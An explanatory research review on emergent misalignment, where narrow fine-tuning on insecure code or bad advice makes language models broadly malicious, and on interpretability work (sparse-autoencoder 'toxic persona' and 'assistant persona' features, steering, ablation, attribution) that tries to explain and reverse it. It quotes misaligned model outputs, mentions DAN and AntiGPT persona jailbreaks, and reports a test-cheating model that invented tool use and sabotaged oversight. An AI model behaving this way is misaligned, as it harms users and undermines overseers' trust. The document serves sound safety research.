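# Whether a fine-tuned language model's internal representations can show why narrow training generalises broadly

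## What is to be explained when narrow training changes a model broadly?

Emergent misalignment is harmful or malicious behaviour that a language model shows on unrelated questions after further training on a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of this finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies and researchers routinely use it to teach a model a task or a style, and they expect little else about the model to change.

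Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 that this expectation can fail. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes the line "Humans should be enslaved by AI" from one reply to a request for three philosophical thoughts.

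Misaligned answers were a minority. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original study found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The amount of data also mattered. Models trained on only 500 unique examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

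Betley's team also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the educational dataset contains the same answers as the harmful one, the code alone cannot account for the effect. The team hypothesised that the educational request explains the assistant's behaviour without malice, whereas unrequested and undisclosed flaws suggest it.

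Later work has weakened this control without overturning it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the educational data and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text resembling the educational requests, the average rate rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The wrapping had little effect on GPT-4o (0.3%). Nadaf used a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and could not reproduce the contrast in its answers. The insecure-code runs gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational runs gave 4.5 to 8.0%. The framing of a request can evidently change what a model generalises from identical code, though not in every model, and part of its effect is to confine the bad behaviour to certain prompts.

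*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, that appears on prompts and in content outside the training subject, and that reflects a real change of behaviour rather than a loss of ability. This definition excludes bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice, as well as unsafe answers from a model that has become too confused to answer safely.

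### How answers become a misalignment rate

Researchers put each question to the model many times, often 50 or 100, because a model samples its wording and can answer differently on each run. A second language model, the judge, then scores the answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The judge, a version of GPT-4o, receives each question and answer in two separate calls. In one it rates the answer's alignment with human values from 0 to 100, or returns a label if the answer is stray program code or a clear refusal. In the other it rates only coherence, on the same scale. Researchers discard code, refusals and answers with a coherence score below 50, then count any remaining answer with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned.

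Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 12 are stray code and 8 are incoherent. Those 20 are excluded, so if 8 of the other 80 score below 30 for alignment, the misalignment rate is 10%. The coherence floor removes incoherent answers because fine-tuning can damage a model, and garbled text may also score low on alignment, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out.

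The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask. The eight selected questions are open-ended: what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it would wish for, how to make a quick buck. The 48 registered questions, which *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes, cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice. The same training gives an average rate of 20% on the eight questions and 6% on the 48, so if another study found 12% on different questions, that would not show whether its effect was stronger or weaker. In *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, longer evaluation prompts also substantially shifted the measured misalignment, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a prompt or adding a random token to its end can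 influence the behaviour.

Studies also differ in their judges and cut-offs. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers* discards only answers with a coherence score below 30. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used 44 questions and a stricter judge, which does not count a mere wish for more power as misaligned. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same answers under different rules to measure how much these choices matter. For one model, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether scores exactly at the threshold counted. For another, trained on bad legal advice, changing only how a score of exactly 30 was treated moved the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%, because judges tend to give round scores. Averaging over the probabilities that the judge assigned to each possible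 score gave 32.7% under either treatment.

Comparisons within one set-up are much more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five alignment thresholds, from 20 to 40, to about 509,000 scored answers. In more than 96% of its 75 runs, the direction of the change after a further round of training stayed the same across thresholds. A rate is therefore informative when compared with a control that answered the same questions under the same judge, but comparing it with a figure from a different set-up is close to meaningless.

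Even a well-measured rate leaves out what kind of misbehaviour the model shows. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and compared the usual eight-question rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The rate tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across these models but still shifted the discrimination score by 0.18. An internal explanation fitted to a single rate may therefore cover several different changes.

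### Why researchers moved from insecure code to bad advice

The insecure-code dataset is hard to use for studying a model's internals. Training on it has weak effects on many open-weight models, and the trained models tend to answer ordinary questions with code, which the judge discards. The effect is stronger in GPT-4o, but outsiders can't access its weights.

Edward Turner and colleagues therefore deliberately fine-tuned models to show the behaviour in a form that is convenient to study. They called these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Their best-known datasets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the format, in which a user makes an innocuous request and the assistant gives a subtly harmful reply. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's team produced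 the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. With 14 billion parameters, a fine-tuned model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. When misaligned answers are frequent and coherent, it is much easier to see whether an intervention has reduced them.

Wang and colleagues built similar data for GPT-4o in eight areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 requests in each. For every request they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong advice in any one area caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. A model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to get money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

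One drawback of training on advice is that it is closer to the test questions than code is. A model trained on risky financial tips is still near its training subject when someone asks how to make a quick buck. Domingues and colleagues therefore remove test items that share a subject with the training data. Superficial features of a dataset can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. After the safe phase, the model seemed immune to a second round of bad advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the team equalised the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

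Low rates of misalignment should also be compared with the rate after training on odd but harmless data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on unpopular aesthetic preferences and found that 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful examples therefore does not by itself show that their harmfulness mattered.

### What researchers measure and alter inside a model

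A model's weights are the internal numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the internal numbers it computes anew for each text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations and therefore the model's answers.

The most important activations here form the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this is a list of 5,120 numbers at every token, which passes through 48 layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to these numbers, so the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs.

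Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to make the organisms. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has about 26 million entries, but a rank-1 addition to it needs only 10,240 numbers. At rank 1, A measures one pattern in the matrix's input, and B adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to that measurement. Rao and colleagues worked with a rank-1 adapter of this kind and with one of rank 32. Rank 1 is enough to produce emergent misalignment, which is a strong reason to hope for a simple internal account, though a small change in the weights can still have complicated effects in later layers.

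A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and the position of an activation along it may track a concept or a trait. Researchers often find one by subtraction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method for personality traits: average the activations from answers that show the trait, average those from answers that do not, and take the difference. With the direction scaled to length 1 and called r, two operations on an activation x follow, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out for the case of refusals:

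- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: x becomes x + αr, where α sets the strength.
- Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction: x becomes x − (x·r)r.

An activation with only three numbers, x = (2, 11, 7), can illustrate ablation and steering along the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The product x·r is 2 × 0.6 + 11 × 0.8 + 7 × 0 = 10, so x extends 10 units along r. Ablating r removes 10r = (6, 8, 0) and leaves (−4, 3, 7). The product of this remainder with r is zero (−2.4 + 2.4 = 0), and nothing later in the network can recover from it how far x extended along r. The third number is unchanged because the third number of r is 0. Steering with α = 5 instead adds 5r to x, giving (5, 15, 7), which extends 15 units along r. Researchers can also ablate several directions at once. These directions span a subspace, whose rank is the number of independent directions.

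Almost any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes, so both operations need a matched random control, which is the same intervention with a random direction of equal size or a random subspace of equal rank. If the random version has no effect, the result depends on the particular direction or subspace. The match is rarely perfect, because an extracted direction may carry far more of the activation than a random one, and ablating it then disturbs the activation much more. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction carries on average only 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length. Nadaf matched rank, layers and type of operation, but acknowledges that no control matched the share of the activation removed.

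### Four questions in one "why"

According to Domingues and colleagues, researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly, partly because the supporters of each account have tested it on their own mix of models, data and code. The accounts also answer different questions.

To describe what changed inside the model, researchers run the same prompts through it before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations, sometimes after using a sparse autoencoder to translate them into more readable components. Any fine-tuning changes something, so a useful description has to distinguish models trained on harmful examples from models trained on the same requests with good answers. It should also still apply when the training is repeated with a different random seed.

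Whether the change causes the behaviour has to be tested separately. Gupta and colleagues reserve causal claims about a mechanism for studies that intervene and test rival explanations. They illustrate why with classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect deception from activations. The classifiers wrongly flagged 87 to 100% of the harmless examples in several groups, such as sarcasm and an actor reciting a line. They were detecting something that correlated with deception in the training examples but was not deception. If the direction causes emergent misalignment, steering the original model along it should produce the behaviour, and ablating it in the fine-tuned model should reduce the behaviour. Both tests need random controls and a check that the model can still do ordinary tasks. Steering alone is weak evidence, because a direction may be able to make a model malicious even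 if fine-tuning did not act through it.

Fine-tuning may have created a direction that passes these tests, or strengthened one already in the model. To tell which, researchers have to look for the structure in the model before the narrow training, without using the misaligned version, and then test whether the later change works through it. Finding it there still would not show when it first formed. Nadaf's extraction starts from a model that had already gone through assistant training, and the study leaves open whether the structure arose then or in the original training on general text. Earlier checkpoints or models with different pretraining data could settle this. *Alignment Pretraining* takes the second approach and fine-tunes four models on the same bad advice, one of them pretrained on filtered text and two on text with extra examples of misaligned or aligned AI.

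The hardest question is why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would have been enough. A model can learn to give bad medical answers without also learning to recommend bank robbery. Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of answer. On the inference account, the examples act as evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and a change in that author affects the model's output on every subject. On the accumulation account, the updates that serve the narrow task happen to run along directions that also govern other behaviour, so the breadth is a by-product. If a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects, misalignment should increase on the inference account and decrease on the accumulation account, where it is a by-product of separate tasks.

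Explaining why training produces a broad change rather than a narrow one requires a comparison model that has learned the narrow task equally well and stayed aligned elsewhere. Researchers must then show what made that solution harder for training to reach or keep. One way to look for such a model is to vary the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a step training takes at each point. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules on one model and one dataset. None combined a similar or lower training loss (the error on the training examples) with better behaviour elsewhere. This suggests that the broad solution does not depend on one particular schedule, but a search over schedules in a single setting cannot show that no narrow solution exists.

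## Which readable features change inside the model?

The difference between a model's average activations before and after fine-tuning consists of thousands of numbers, none with an obvious meaning. To describe the change in words, researchers first need to break activations into parts that a person can interpret. The most detailed attempt to do this for emergent misalignment is the OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, which used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o.

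### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) explains, it consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of non-negative numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activation:

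x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each f is how strongly that direction is active. Researchers call the directions features, or sometimes latents.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 2), b is zero and the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation can be written using the first three directions, with strengths 3, 4 and 2. Training favours a shorter description that uses only two directions, 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1). Researchers hope that a direction which shortens the description of many activations corresponds to something that recurs in the texts, such as a topic, a tone or a type of speaker.

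Wang's team trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which is the model before it learned to act as an assistant. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which only 64 can be active at any one token. The team trained it on about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. They then applied the same autoencoder to the assistant version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. This makes the two sets of activations comparable, but if fine-tuning created an entirely new direction, the autoencoder could only represent it as a mixture of old ones.

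The features come without names. To interpret one, the team read the passages on which it was most active and asked OpenAI's o3 model for a description. They also used the logit lens, which compares the feature's direction with the vectors that the model under study uses to choose its output tokens. A feature's name is therefore an interpretation, and some are much better supported than others.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change features substantially. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning on four ordinary tasks, including school mathematics and the use of software tools. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, but the similarity fell as low as 0.557 when the same activations were rewritten as features. A sparse autoencoder can exaggerate small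 changes because a feature that falls just below the cut-off is set to zero. A comparison model trained on harmless data is therefore especially important here.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang's team began with nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different subjects and one on insecure code. They ran their 44 evaluation questions through the original model and each fine-tuned model, averaged every feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message, and calculated how much that average rose after fine-tuning. They numbered the features in order of average rise across the nine models, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

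The team used this ranking only to shorten the list, because steering the model with each of the 2.1 million features and grading the answers would have been impractical. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding the feature's direction at every token with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. They kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment and tried each at fifteen strengths between 0.05 and 0.75. For each feature, they recorded the misalignment rate at the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

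The ten features with the strongest effects are listed below. The first four steer most strongly.

| Feature | Label | Text on which it is most active | Some of the closest output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | toxic persona | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, executions |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | satire encouraging unethical or reckless schemes | align, preferably, missions |
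| #31 | sarcasm/satire | sarcastic tone in reported speech | fake, pretend, Galileo |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter | magically, idiot, scheme |
| #340 | "what not to do" | sarcastic reversals of common sense | misuse, dishonest, prematurely |
| #274 | conflict in fiction | fan fiction from many franchises | punish, creepy, sinister |
| #401 | miscellaneous fiction | narrative text of mixed genres | liberated, rescued, otherwise |
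| #249 | understatement | played-down events in fiction | casually, harmless, ordinary |
| #269 | scathing review | snarky reviews | miserable, pathetic, dreadful |
| #573 | first-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue | relish, joy, embrace |

Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm, directly or loosely. This makes some sense, since the advice in the training data, like sarcastic advice, is the opposite of what is sensible. In chat data, the three strongest sarcasm features are most active when a user asks the assistant to be sarcastic. Their directions are more alike than random ones but still distinct.

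Steering the misaligned models against each of the ten features also reduced misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering against feature #10 almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal advice. The same summary notes that answers steered towards misalignment are sometimes incoherent or break off abruptly. Steering against a feature can also subtract more from the activations than fine-tuning added, so it doesn't establish that the rise in the feature caused the behaviour.

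### What the "toxic persona" feature tracks

In web text, feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. One of OpenAI's examples is a wartime transcript in which a German pilot laughs about firing on a crowded market square. In conversations with chatbots, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

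Wang's team tested whether feature #10 tracks jailbreaks in general or only those that give the model a new character. They took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model pick out the jailbreaks that describe a transgressive persona in detail, such as the well-known "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). A randomly chosen persona jailbreak activated the feature more strongly than an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and more strongly than another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. Since other jailbreaks also ask for forbidden content, the feature appears to track a type of character more than the harmfulness of the request. Steering GPT-4o with it makes the model answer like a comically evil villain, for example by wishing for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The team calls it a persona feature for these reasons, although other researchers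 dispute that "persona" is the right word for what changes in emergent misalignment.

The rise in feature #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Several of the top features also separated them well using activations from a single question, especially one designed to elicit misaligned answers. These results are partly circular, because the team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. But feature #10 was also active in the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used in the ranking.

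As a more demanding test, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written datasets, some flawed and some sound, including real vulnerable code and wrong mathematics answers. After five to ten training steps, some models began to give answers that the judge scored as misaligned. However, training on flawed data had only slightly and inconsistently worse effects than training on sound data, and misaligned answers appeared together with incoherent ones. With a limit on incoherence, the misalignment rate stayed below 1%. Feature #10 was not very active in these models, so it helped to distinguish emergent misalignment from a different fault that can produce a similar misalignment rate.

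Feature #10 can also become more active before misaligned behaviour appears. The team trained models on 6,000 examples while varying the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code they appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. In both cases, feature #10 was already substantially more active at 5% bad examples, when the measured misalignment rate was still 0%. Similarly, a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests showed 0% misalignment on the main evaluation, yet feature #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely to pretend it had used tools it lacked, to sabotage oversight and to invent facts.

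These results make feature #10 a promising warning sign, but they also show that a raised level of it does not by itself produce misaligned answers to the usual questions. The rise must either pass some threshold or occur alongside other changes.

A little data can reverse the process. When the team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, the misalignment rate fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. Some other kinds of misbehaviour declined more slowly, and a few had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Feature #10 fell along with the misalignment rate, but after the health advice it remained above its starting level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another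 subject seem to suppress the broad behaviour without fully undoing what the model learned.

### How a villain could help with car maintenance

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas during pre-training, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make the wrong answers more likely. Since these personas are associated with many behaviours, the model's answers to unrelated questions change too.

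To test one step of this explanation, the team steered the original GPT-4o with feature #10 and measured its training loss on each dataset. Steering lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Activating the feature therefore helps the model with the narrow task even with no other change to the model. This is good evidence that training could favour the feature, but a narrower change might have lowered the loss just as well.

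Further evidence comes from the written reasoning of another model. The team used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out a chain of thought before answering. The model generated its own answers, and a grader gave higher scores to inaccurate advice or insecure code. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. The retrained models sometimes named another character, such as "AntiGPT", DAN or a "bad boy" persona, and did so on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

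A score carries far less information than a full example answer, so these models couldn't have copied a malicious style from training examples. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning instead draws on a representation the model already has. The chains of thought fit that account, but what a model writes about a persona may not reflect the internal cause of its answer.

The team also ran the fine-tuning experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before this training, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. After training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the standard model. In the reinforcement learning experiments, by contrast, versions of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the standard version.

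### Different data raise different features

Wang's team tested their models on a larger set of 179 prompts and profiled the kinds of misbehaviour each model showed, such as illegal recommendations and factual errors.

The insecure-code model differed most from the others. It was less misaligned than the advice models in every category, but a larger share of its bad answers concerned a desire for control or violations of privacy. The advice models were more likely to give users harmful advice. Advice models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended illegal actions less often than those trained on obviously wrong answers, and gave fewer absurd or satirical replies.

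Steering with different features also produced different profiles. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas sarcasm feature #31 could cause factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models matched the profile of any single feature.

The features that rose after each kind of training partly explain these differences. Obviously wrong advice tended to raise the features for satire (#31) and sarcasm in fiction (#55), while subtly wrong advice tended to raise the feature for understatement (#249). Steering with #55 affected satirical and absurd answers more than steering with any other feature, and #55 was most active in the models that gave more of these answers. This plausibly links the feature to a specific behaviour, though the team trained only one model per dataset for this comparison. They say they have a limited understanding of how the features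 relate to behaviour, and suggest that explaining it may require tracing how features interact inside the network.

### Features that fall

So far the search had covered only features that rise. A feature that fine-tuning suppresses is hard to notice in the fine-tuned model alone, because it is no longer very active there. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports that in another fine-tuned model, eight of the 20 features that shifted most had fallen, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active after training.

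In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the same analysis of GPT-4o for the 1,000 features that fell most after training on bad advice. The researchers numbered these from the bottom of the ranking, so #-1 fell the most. They then steered the misaligned models positively with each feature to see whether restoring it would restore good behaviour.

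Five of the ten most effective features concern explanations or advice, and two mark answers in question-and-answer texts. The other three are harder to connect with a helpful assistant. One is most active on sad news, another on quotations in official announcements, and the third on legal and financial documents.

Feature #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was the most effective at realigning the models. Steering with it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested and kept incoherence below 1%, whereas every other realigning feature increased incoherence. On web text, #-1 is most active on explanatory, instructional passages. In conversations, it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the dictionary. It is also more active when the model answers a question as an assistant than when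 it answers the same question as a user.

Rising and falling features differ in how they affect misalignment. Rising features such as #10 can steer a model both towards and away from it. Many of the best falling features can realign a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original model causes little misalignment. OpenAI describes the rising features as active drivers and the falling ones as protective. Losing the assistant's usual manner does not by itself make a model's answers malicious. When the researchers steered negatively with #-1, a model that compared the answers described them as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

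The success of steering with #-1 does not mean that the fall in #-1 caused the misalignment, because steering a model strongly towards its normal assistant behaviour might correct many faults, including some that arose in other ways.

### A smaller study of open-weight models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, tried a similar analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the assistant models' activations, using mostly general text and chat conversations. About 0.5% of the autoencoders' training data was insecure code and bad medical advice. They compared activations at the last token before the answer, rather than averaging over the whole prompt, and looked for the 200 features whose directions best matched the change.

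Many of the results resemble those from GPT-4o. One Llama feature is most active on DAN prompts that ask for an evil character, and steering with it makes the model describe plans for mass destruction. Another is most active on prompts for AntiGPT. The Qwen features include sarcasm, fictional villains and cruelty. A feature for nonsense also rose in Llama, and steering with it made the model answer a question about making money with instructions involving sentient jellyfish.

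Arditi and Chen hand-picked ten relevant features in each model and ablated them at a single layer of the misaligned model. Ablation is a useful addition to negative steering because it removes a feature's contribution without pushing the model in the opposite direction. The answers stayed coherent and the misalignment rate fell significantly, but not to zero, so the selected features accounted for only part of the behaviour in these models.

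The choice of features was fairly stable across training runs. When the fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 Llama features appeared every time, including all ten selected features. For Qwen, 158 of the top 200 appeared every time, but only five of the ten selected features did.

Many of the same "bad" features also rose after training on good medical advice, usually less than after bad advice but more than the authors expected. A rise in a villain feature is therefore not by itself a sign of misalignment. The authors guess, with very low confidence, that assistant training strongly suppresses these features and that any further fine-tuning partly releases them.

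The autoencoder's training text also affected the findings. In Llama, an autoencoder trained only on pre-training text revealed substantially fewer relevant features than those trained with chat data. Wang's team found many features using only pre-training text, but their autoencoder was about sixteen times wider and was trained on far more data. Arditi and Chen regard their comparison as preliminary, but it is still a reason not to treat the ten GPT-4o features as a complete list, since another autoencoder might divide the same change into different features.

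### The largest change need not be the cause

Ranking features by how much they change can select some that hardly affect the answer and exclude others that change only slightly but affect it strongly. Steering the selected features can show which ones have little effect, but it cannot recover those the ranking excluded. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between a feature's rank and its steering effect in four open-weight models.

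Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, acknowledge this weakness in their team's earlier method. Their alternative is attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Suppose the model has given a misaligned answer. If a feature helped to cause it, then resetting that feature to its average level should make the answer less probable, and so increase the loss on that answer. Measuring this separately for two million features would be far too slow, so the authors approximate it:

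predicted increase in loss = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass through the network computes g, and the same g works for every feature.

Suppose the gradient along a feature is −0.5, so each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.5. If the activation is 2 units above average along that feature, resetting it to the average is predicted to raise the loss by −(−0.5) × 2 = 1.0. When the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability, an increase of 1.0 cuts that probability to about 37% of what it was. Another feature might be 10 units above its average but have a gradient of only −0.01. Its predicted effect is 0.1, so it matters much less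 to the answer despite being further above its average.

Many features would make any fluent answer more probable. The method filters them out by sampling a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt from the same model, subtracting one answer's attribution from the other's, and averaging the differences over many pairs. It needs only the misaligned model, whereas the earlier method also required a closely related aligned model for comparison.

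They tried it on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They then steered the model with the 100 features that had the largest attribution differences and with the 100 that had the largest activation differences. More of the attribution features could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true, using 148 pairs, of a second model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

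The same feature ranked first by attribution in both models. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and its closest output tokens include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it makes answers aggressive and incendiary, so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. It also caused each fault more strongly than any other feature in either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The two faults look quite different from outside, since one model is hostile and the other is too agreeable. A shared tendency to be extreme may connect them, but the researchers leave the overlap for further investigation.

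Attribution is an approximation because it assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature moves back to its average level. If the loss has flattened out at the current activation, the gradient there is close to zero, and the formula can miss a feature whose removal would matter. Steering is therefore still used as a separate test.

Independent evidence for the approach comes from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which studied eleven tasks on versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The paper proves that observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. For example, if y is zero in every observed case, the rules "output = x" and "output = x + 5y" fit the observations equally well but give different outputs when y changes. The same problem can arise with steering and ablation,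 which often move activations in directions that ordinary prompts do not.

Guo and colleagues then ablated single features and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the effect. Gradient-based predictions were right in 91 to 97% of the cases where ablation had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, fitted to the relation between activations and outputs, were right in 17 to 35%. These experiments did not study emergent misalignment, but they support the general case for choosing features by attribution when the aim is to intervene on them.

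### Searching for a fault that is already known

Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case for this kind of search. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it and could grade it with another model. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the model's other representations probably changed little and the misaligned features were likely among the most prominent changes. After longer or more varied training, an autoencoder built for the original model may no longer describe the new one well. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers might then need tools such as crosscoders, which learn one set of features from the activations of both models.

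To test how much the ranking depended on the evaluation questions, the researchers ranked the features again by their rise in activation, using only 100 random examples from each training dataset. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three strongest sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the top 100 would have found all four. Two of the other six features were not in the top 1,000. Steering, the step that showed which features affect misalignment, still relied on questions written to elicit misalignment, and the researchers do not know how well that step would work for a fault nobody had anticipated.

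## Do different narrow trainings change the model in the same way internally?

A model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice both give malicious answers to questions on unrelated subjects. If the same internal change causes both, one detector or correction might work for many kinds of bad data. Otherwise, each dataset may need its own explanation. Most studies compare models by reducing the change in each one to a single direction, which they can calculate without a sparse autoencoder.

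### One direction for each model

The misalignment direction at a given layer is the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean activation on aligned ones:

v = μ(misaligned) − μ(aligned)

Researchers usually average the activations over the tokens of each answer first. Some take both kinds of answer from the fine-tuned model itself, while others give every model the same fixed answers to read. They then compare the directions of two models by cosine similarity:

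cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose one model's activations average (6, 1) on misaligned answers and (1, 1) on aligned ones. Its misalignment direction is the difference, (5, 0). Another model's averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), so its direction is (4, 3). The dot product of the two directions is 20 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 20/25 = 0.8. Ablating the first model's direction from (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), which removes 64% of the squared length. At a similarity of 0.8, ablating a direction taken from another model should therefore remove much, but not all, of the change.

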